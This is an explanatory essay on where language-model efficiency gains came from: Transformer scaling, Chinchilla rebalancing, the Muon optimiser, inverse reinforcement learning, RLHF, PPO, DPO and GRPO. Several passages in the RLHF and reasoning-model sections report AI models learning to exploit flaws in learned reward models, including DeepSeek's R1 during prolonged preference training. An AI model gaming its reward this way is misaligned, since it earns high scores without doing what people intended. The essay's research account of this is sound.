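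Next they reverted four of these choices at once, which gave a network much like the 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that this network would need about 3.5 times as much compute as the modern one. It needed only 1.33 times as much, or 2.7 times when comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. The group attributes the gap to old components working badly in a modern network, much as a Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Swapping components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each is worth.

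The group took estimates from other work for improvements that are hard to test in such a small network: 3x for better datasets, 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of the network into many "experts" and send each token through only a few. The total is about 76x. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated about 22,000x for roughly the same period.

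### Two gains that grow with compute

Gundlach's team looked for the missing factor of 290 by training LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. They fitted a curve L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α) to the results for each architecture, where L is the loss, C is compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by 19% in a modern Transformer and by 14% in an LSTM.

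Because of that difference, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the group takes as the size of a leading training run in 2023, its curves imply that switching to the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the later refinements help about as much in a large model as in a small one.

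The second gain that depends on scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of text. Training takes about 6ND operations for a model with N weights and D tokens of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.4 times larger and used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They demonstrated this with their Chinchilla model, and a common rule of thumb since then has been about 20 tokens per weight. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from this rebalancing using the published formulas, rather than measuring it. It is 3.7x at 2023 levels of compute and was much smaller for the models of 2020.

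The reconstructed gain is about 3,360x, including 2.6x from improvements that do not depend on scale. Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated using logarithms. The switch to the Transformer accounts for log 352/log 3,360 ≈ 72% and Chinchilla rebalancing for another 16%, or 88% together. The Transformer is an architecture, but it came before the breakthrough in pre-training. Rebalancing changes neither the optimiser nor the architecture.

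The obvious weakness is that the 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the final experiments, which took three days on eight GPUs. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still agreeing at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485x or 35,860x. The ablations also tested very poor language models, since a loss of 5.3 means uncertainty among about 200 tokens. Researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs much less carefully than Transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap between them. However, the test texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably hides some of the Transformer's advantage.

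The paper's total has changed between versions, which is another reason to treat it with caution. An earlier version put it above 20,000x at about 10²³ operations, and both Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* still rely on that version. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more reliable than any of the totals, because it holds in every variation the team tried.

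### Why estimates of the yearly rate disagree

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their formula, each passing year has the same effect on the loss as making the model and the dataset larger by a constant factor. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year (95% confidence interval about 1.8x to 6.3x).

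This estimate includes better data, because the method can't separate good text from efficient use of text. The model also gives the Transformer the same advantage at every scale, with a central estimate of 7.2x. If that advantage grows with compute, the model will attribute that growth to new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise when measured against ordinary Transformers.

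Estimates from recent models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the least training compute used to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline is 16x a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusts most is about 60x. These figures measure how fast followers can catch up with a result that someone has already achieved. Followers can learn from the leader's outputs, and the figures include the effects of everything done after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. The figures are therefore poor evidence about optimisers and architectures, even if they correctly measure the fall in training compute.

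Writing for Epoch AI, Ho now estimates progress at around 10x a year for training as a whole, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He acknowledges that this estimate is shaky and mentions Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's 2024 paper suggests, because the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods. Ho also finds his estimate hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suggests two possible explanations, better data and gains that grow with scale.

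Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the first candidate directly. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by 12.0x compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by 3.7x. They measured performance on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which may favour carefully filtered educational text. Changing both together saved 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total, well short of the 44x expected from multiplying the separate savings. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, and that the main value of better recipes was to keep very large training runs from failing, which an experiment on small models can't show.

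In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates how much progress since 2018 remains after excluding data, the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes and 2x for tricks that Gundlach's team didn't cover. Together these make less than 10x in about eight years, or roughly 30% a year. He keeps methods for handling long texts separate because he couldn't put a number on them, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

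Byrnes checked the figure against nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot cheaply, which AI agents have since helped to tune. A model trained with nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning method and network, 2.5x from software that uses the chips better, and 8x from data. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so the split shows little more than that his account is possible.

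| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 1.3x | Core methods since 2018, without the Transformer, Chinchilla or data |
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | Compute for a benchmark score in small models, with better recipes and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Reconstructed gain at the largest budgets, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7x | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023, including data |
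| Epoch AI | 10x | Best guess for all training, including after pre-training |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Compute to catch up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 |

For the question of what happened to optimisers and architectures, the rows at the top are the relevant ones.

### A speedrun with many small records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model with about 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The data are fixed, and contributors must publish their code and training curves, so the records show how a design improved step by step. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (March 2026), Gundlach analysed the records and found a total gain of roughly 30x. Most records were only slightly faster than the one before.

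He asked an AI model, Claude, to assign each record to a single category, and architecture changes were the largest group. These were adjustments such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, and none was as large a change as the Transformer. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed only about a 1.1x speedup, though the starting code was already well optimised.

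Gundlach converts the total into 1.6x a year by spreading it over the seven years since GPT-2, whose design the competition started from. But the records date from 2024 onwards, so a loose group of contributors made a small model about 30 times cheaper to train in around two years. Some of that gain came from adopting improvements that other people had published since 2019. Some of it may be useless elsewhere, and the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that certain tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Even so, the result is some evidence against Byrnes's view that people soon get close to the best possible efficiency, because thousands of people already knew the task well and contributors still found large improvements once there was a competition.

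### How Muon works

The speedrun's best-known product is Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and others introduced in late 2024. Unlike Adam, it works on a whole matrix of weights at once, starting with a running sum of the matrix's gradients:

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the update along each one. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

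W ← W − η · UVᵀ

Suppose the strengths along two directions are 10 and 0.1. SGD with momentum moves the weights 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both. This lets the network learn from consistent but faint patterns.

Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead shrinks M until no strength exceeds 1, then applies the following formula five times:

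X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each step replaces a strength s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 in practice. Muon needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average instead of two. It updates only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW usually updates the other parameters.

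### Does Muon's advantage shrink in larger models?

*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser needed only 48–52% of AdamW's compute at every size tested. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many such comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. They then tuned 11 optimisers with equal care. The best ones, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. They predict from their curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

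In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such decline. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, as long as they used the right rules to adjust the learning rate and other settings for the network's width. With the wrong rules, the advantage soon vanished. They point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%. A slightly wrong setting can therefore create or hide a gain of this size.

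Work from 2026 mostly suggests that the gain survives, though its size varies. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon was again about 10% ahead at 1.2 billion weights, while a variant called MuonH was 20–30% ahead, with a larger gain in longer runs. In *LoopTitan* (2026), ordinary Muon's lead shrank as training got longer. AdamW needed 1.53 times as much text to match a short Muon run, and 1.39 times as much to match one nearly three times as long. Another variant, in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), reached AdamW's loss on large mixture-of-experts models with about half the compute.

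NVIDIA trained the largest models in these comparisons, with up to 72 billion weights. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. The difference mattered most when each update used a very large batch of text, up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. Large batches let a developer spread one training run over more chips, so Muon can be worth using even if it saves little compute.

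Ordinary Muon thus seems to be 1.1 to 1.5 times as efficient as a well-tuned AdamW, and at least part of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw probably came from their settings. Developers seem convinced, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the leading open mixture-of-experts models since 2025 with disclosed recipes use Muon as the main optimiser.

### Did pre-training bring better designs sooner?

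The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues has the most direct test of an acceleration. They split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the rate of progress before and after. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only at the 2017 split, and they had too little data to detect a modest change. The Transformer appeared in 2017, and if its advantage grows with compute, that alone could explain the faster rate.

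The three years after 2018 brought better normalisation, new activation functions, rotary encoding and mixture-of-experts Transformers. No new optimiser displaced Adam and AdamW in that time, and Muon came six years after the breakthrough. Mixture-of-experts models could be the most important of these changes. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7x and 20x from them in large training runs, and found that the gain grows with compute. But the idea of combining experts dates from 1991, and researchers built a very large version around LSTMs in 2017.

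Few of these designs depend on next-word prediction. The Transformer was useful for translation before anyone pre-trained it on plain text, and it now generates images. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers that learned from labels. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs with equal data. AdamW was ahead on the language models when training time was equal, because the standard Muon code took up over half of the training time in such small models. Money and attention are a better explanation for work this general than a poor fit between older designs and the new objective.

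Next-word prediction may have helped most by making larger training runs worthwhile. Translation systems need pairs of matching sentences, which are in limited supply. Once ordinary text was enough, developers had a reason to spend far more on compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, all the improvements since the LSTM add up to only about 20x at 10¹⁶ operations, and the rest of their 3,360x appears only in larger runs. Forethought adds that scale makes good designs easier to recognise, since even a clumsy Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's budgets. A new learning algorithm can therefore raise the value of an existing architecture, provided that someone pays for the larger training runs.

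## Inverse reinforcement learning and rewards learned from people

A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because web pages often continue that way. In 2022, OpenAI researchers greatly reduced this problem by training models on a reward learned from people's judgements. The method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which people sometimes cite as the kind of breakthrough that would speed up progress in optimisers and architectures. Learned rewards made language models much more useful with about 2% more compute, but developers kept the same optimisers and almost the same networks.

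### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and the program looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the basic mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose an expert always takes the best action, and let R list the reward for being in each situation. Then R can explain the expert's behaviour if, for every alternative action a,

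(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P* and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the expert's action and under action a. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount on later rewards. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each situation for someone who acts like the expert. The condition therefore requires only that the expert's action leads to situations at least as good, on average, as the alternatives do.

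Too many rewards meet this condition. If R meets it, so does 10R. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the expert's actions look much better than the alternatives. They also added a penalty, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that it favours rewards that are zero in most situations. This method gives a single reward, which may not be the correct one.

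More data of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward. They also show that if people choose somewhat randomly, watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can narrow it down. The ambiguity may not matter much for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never finds that reward.

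### A formula for imperfect people

Real people also make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward for which their behaviour is exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by giving every possible path ζ a probability:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ)/Z(θ)

For a driver, f_ζ counts features of a route, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The weights θ are the reward for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions that match the average feature counts in people's behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages. Two routes with the same total reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a route e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

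Training compares the average feature counts in the data with those the model predicts. If drivers average five miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts three, training raises the weight on motorway miles.

Ziebart's group tried this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips the model had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The best rival method reached 77.7%, and a model that predicted the fastest route reached 72.4%. The gain over earlier inverse methods was small. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 road features, so it had no neural network architecture to redesign.

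### Imitation as a contest between networks

Many inverse methods had to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem, adjust the reward a little and then solve the problem again. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this by borrowing the training signal of adversarial networks. Their discriminator D looks at a situation s and an action a, and estimates the probability that they came from the learner and not from the expert. The learner's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, tries to fool it:

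min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that counts.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while simply copying the expert's actions never reached more than 60% of the expert's performance. The method needed fewer demonstrations than copying, but it took about as much practice in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, so there is no sign that it saved compute.

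Five months later, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that one form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is an adversarial network. They gave the discriminator a special form:

D(τ) = p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z

Here τ is a sequence of situations and actions, c is its learned cost (the negative of its reward), and q is the probability that the policy produces it. D is now the probability that τ came from the expert. The first formula gives the ideal discriminator for any adversarial network, and the second is Ziebart's formula. Training the discriminator therefore fits a reward, and training the generator finds a policy that earns it.

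The proof requires q to be known. Most adversarial image generators cannot compute it, but a language model can compute the probability of any text it writes. Finn's group argued that adversarial training might be worthwhile even when q can be computed, because a model without enough capacity to fit all its data will, if trained by plain prediction, spread its probability too widely and assign some of it to very poor outputs.

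The group hoped that researchers in the two fields would exchange techniques, especially for making training more stable. They did to some extent. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), for example, credits Ho and Ermon's theory with inspiring its analysis of a new adversarial objective. This exchange improved the theory of learning algorithms but did little for the other parts of the system. Ho and Ermon used networks with two hidden layers of 100 tanh units. They trained the discriminator with Adam and the policy with TRPO, a 2015 method that limits how far a policy can change in one step. TRPO is arguably an optimiser, but its inventors developed it for ordinary reinforcement learning.

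### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks better. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A network predicts the reward at every moment of a clip. If R_A and R_B are the sums for two clips, the model assumes that a person prefers A with probability

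P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is Ziebart's formula for a choice between two paths. The loss for each comparison is −log P for the clip the person chose.

Suppose the network predicts totals of 3 for A and 2 for B. The formula then gives a probability of e³/(e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73 that the person chooses A. If the person does choose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two totals a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the totals in the other direction 2.7 times as strongly. Christiano's group also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the influence of any one careless answer.

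Three processes run at once: the agent practises on the predicted reward, people compare clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward network learns from their answers. Running them together matters because, when people made all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Agents for seven Atari games were trained with 5,500 comparisons each. They learned a lot in most games, but the Qbert agent failed to get past the first level. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Teaching a simulated robot to backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Every result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences between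 tasks mean little.

The method saved human effort. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the group estimates that a separate reward network cuts the amount of behaviour people need to judge about a thousandfold. To train the agents, the group adapted TRPO and another existing method to the learned reward. It kept settings that already worked for ordinary rewards and changed only TRPO's bonus for trying varied actions, because a reward that changes during training calls for more exploration.

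### How a small model beat GPT-3

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became much more important when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that about 40 hired contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings with the same loss as in 2017. Finally, they used 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

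The resulting models are called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

The added training used only 1.8% as much compute as pre-training GPT-3. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Imitating the written answers took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. These figures leave out the compute used for the reward model and failed experiments, as well as the contractors' pay.

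Since all sizes of GPT-3 read the same amount of text, the small model also used over 100 times less compute in pre-training. One could call this a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100x, though only as measured by the contractors' preferences. The prompts mostly came from people who already used early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3, and when the judges were contractors who had produced no training data. The reinforcement learning made the models worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reversed most of the decline.

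Learned rewards produced only part of the gain. Training GPT-3 to imitate the written answers already made it better than GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and reinforcement learning then improved it further.

### PPO and DPO

What changed rapidly after InstructGPT was the algorithm for this last stage. The usual goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the language model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the new model for drifting away from the old one, which makes it harder to earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

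InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method from 2017. The model writes some answers, the reward model scores them, and a value network estimates what score was to be expected. The difference is the advantage A. PPO then raises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a good token once it has become 20% more likely, so one batch of answers can't change the model too much. An ordinary optimiser such as Adam still makes the actual changes to the weights.

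Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers. The policy that maximises the goal above is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), which has the same exponential form as Ziebart's formula. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, so one can put this expression straight into the preference model:

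L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

Here σ is the sigmoid, y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one. Suppose β = 0.1, and the preferred answer has become four times as likely as before while the other answer has become half as likely. The bracket is then log 4 − log ½ ≈ 2.08, and the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0.208) ≈ 0.55. This is well below 1, so training will keep raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In effect, DPO does inverse reinforcement learning with the language model as the reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) says it is the most widely adopted method of learning from preferences because it is simple and efficient.

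DPO's weakness is that its loss doesn't penalise answers outside the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where people have compared only the first two. DPO can reach a perfect loss while putting 90% of the probability on the third. PPO would not do this if the original model never gives that answer, because the penalty for drifting from that model would be infinite. In the paper's dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

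PPO needed careful adjustment before it did this well. Xu's group measured how often a model with 34 billion weights solved programming problems within five attempts:

| Training | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With rescaled advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
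| With a slowly updated reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO made the model worse, but adding three known techniques made it better than it was before PPO. This is consistent with existing settings working poorly for a new objective, and the fixes came within about two years of InstructGPT. None of them is a new optimiser or architecture, though larger batches change how one uses the optimiser. The reward in this experiment came from running the programs on test cases, so the table is evidence about PPO, not about rewards learned from people.

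PPO's lead is smaller on preference data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses the same starting models and data for both methods, and finds PPO ahead by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness. Better data improved results by up to 8% in the same experiments, compared with 2.5% for choosing PPO, according to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). The review also puts PPO's training compute at four to eight times DPO's, so PPO's advantage might disappear at equal compute.

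Researchers have proposed many variations on DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on school mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and five runs for each. None was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse. Li compares this to the finding that later adversarial losses did not consistently beat the original adversarial loss. Rankings also changed with model size, and SimPO came first at 7 billion weights, two points ahead of DPO.

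However, Li used the same learning rate throughout, which may have put some alternatives at a disadvantage. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) finds that DPO's results depend strongly on the learning rate and β, and that both need retuning for each model and dataset. The comparison of adversarial losses was fairer in this respect because each loss had its own hyperparameter search.

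### Effects on optimisers and networks

Learned rewards had little visible effect on how developers pre-train language models. InstructGPT kept GPT-3's architecture. Its reward model was the same kind of network, with the last layer replaced to produce a single score instead of next-token probabilities. When a reward model with 175 billion weights proved unstable in training, Ouyang's group used one with 6 billion. Using a smaller network was easier than designing a better optimiser, which the instability might otherwise have prompted someone to do.

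A better optimiser would also have saved little compute. One that made InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ten times as efficient would have saved 54 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.5% of the compute used for pre-training, which is less than a 2% improvement in pre-training would have saved.

Recent work still concentrates on objectives. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) proposes another way to learn from fixed comparisons, partly because PPO needs a value network and is sensitive to its settings. GRPO, a relative of PPO, removes the value network. Li trained every method with AdamW, so the comparison of losses is fair but doesn't show whether some of them would work better with a different optimiser. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys this whole area as a form of inverse reinforcement learning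 and attributes the success of large models to more compute, data and weights.

### The money that followed ChatGPT

A defender of the claim could reply that learned rewards sped up research indirectly, by making a product that people wanted. Xu's group lists ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the most successful applications of PPO. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion. Some of the money that came into the field must have paid for work on optimisers and architectures.

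It is harder to show that this work then sped up. The main statistical study of language-model efficiency ends in 2023, which is too early to show whether it did. The very high catch-up rates measured for 2023 to 2025 are consistent with an acceleration, but they reflect much more than optimisers and architectures. Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun two years after ChatGPT. Its inventors may have benefited from the general excitement, but the speedrun used only eight GPUs, so it did not need billions of dollars.

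Designs that make text cheaper to generate are a more plausible result of ChatGPT's success, since answering millions of users takes a lot of compute. In 2023, several developers adopted a form of attention in which groups of query vectors share keys and values, which reduces what the model stores for each token. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a version that compresses the keys and values. But a Google researcher had published the most extreme form of sharing in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so user demand probably did more to spread the idea than to produce it.

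It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT's success was due to learned rewards. ChatGPT was free, had a simple chat window, and used a stronger pre-trained model than the original GPT-3. A chatbot trained only to imitate written answers would probably have been worse, but it might still have attracted much of the same money.

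## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards since 2024

A reward model trained on people's judgements makes mistakes, and a language model that trains on its scores for long enough learns to exploit those mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers instead, so developers can train for much longer. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, made this approach famous. Researchers improved the method quickly, but they mostly changed the learning algorithm and the software that runs it. A few new architectures followed, but no widely adopted new optimiser did. Capabilities have also risen faster since 2024, partly because developers spent far more on compute and training tasks.

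### How reasoning models learn

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI hasn't published much about how it trained o1, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and shows that o1's results improved with both more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the US, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

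DeepSeek described its method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a language model that had only been pre-trained. For each update, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but not for the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew to thousands of tokens.

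R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added training on readable examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. That round used rewards learned from preferences only in the last 400 of its 1,700 updates, because longer training on them led the model to exploit flaws in them.

### Four answers to one question

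DeepSeek's update rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. PPO's value network is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of an answer. GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same question instead. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r))/std(r)

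Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with clipping as in PPO. If two answers are correct, correct answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones get −1. If all four are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

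GRPO and checkable rewards both predate R1. Xu's group used test cases as the reward for PPO in early 2024. DeepSeekMath used GRPO with a learned reward model and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and raised its score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. R1-Zero combined GRPO with checkable rewards, a much larger model and answers of up to 65,536 tokens. The breakthrough was therefore mostly the discovery that this kind of training keeps working over long runs and produces long, useful reasoning.

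### What changed after o1

The three years after o1 end in September 2027, so some follow-on gains may still be to come. These are the main changes so far:

| Part of the system | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | March 2025 | DAPO: looser clipping, no penalty for drifting from the original model |
| Update rule | March 2025 | Dr. GRPO: no division by the standard deviation |
| Update rule | June 2025 | CISPO: clipped tokens still count |
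| Update rule | July 2025 | GSPO: clipping for whole answers |
| Update rule | January 2026 | SDPO: the model corrects its own failed attempts |
| Architecture | June 2025 | MiniMax-M1: mostly linear attention |
| Architecture | September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: sparse attention |
| Architecture | October 2025 | Kimi Linear: mostly linear attention |
| Training system | 2025 | PipelineRL: new weights in the middle of an answer |
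| Training system | June 2025 | More precise numbers in the last layer |

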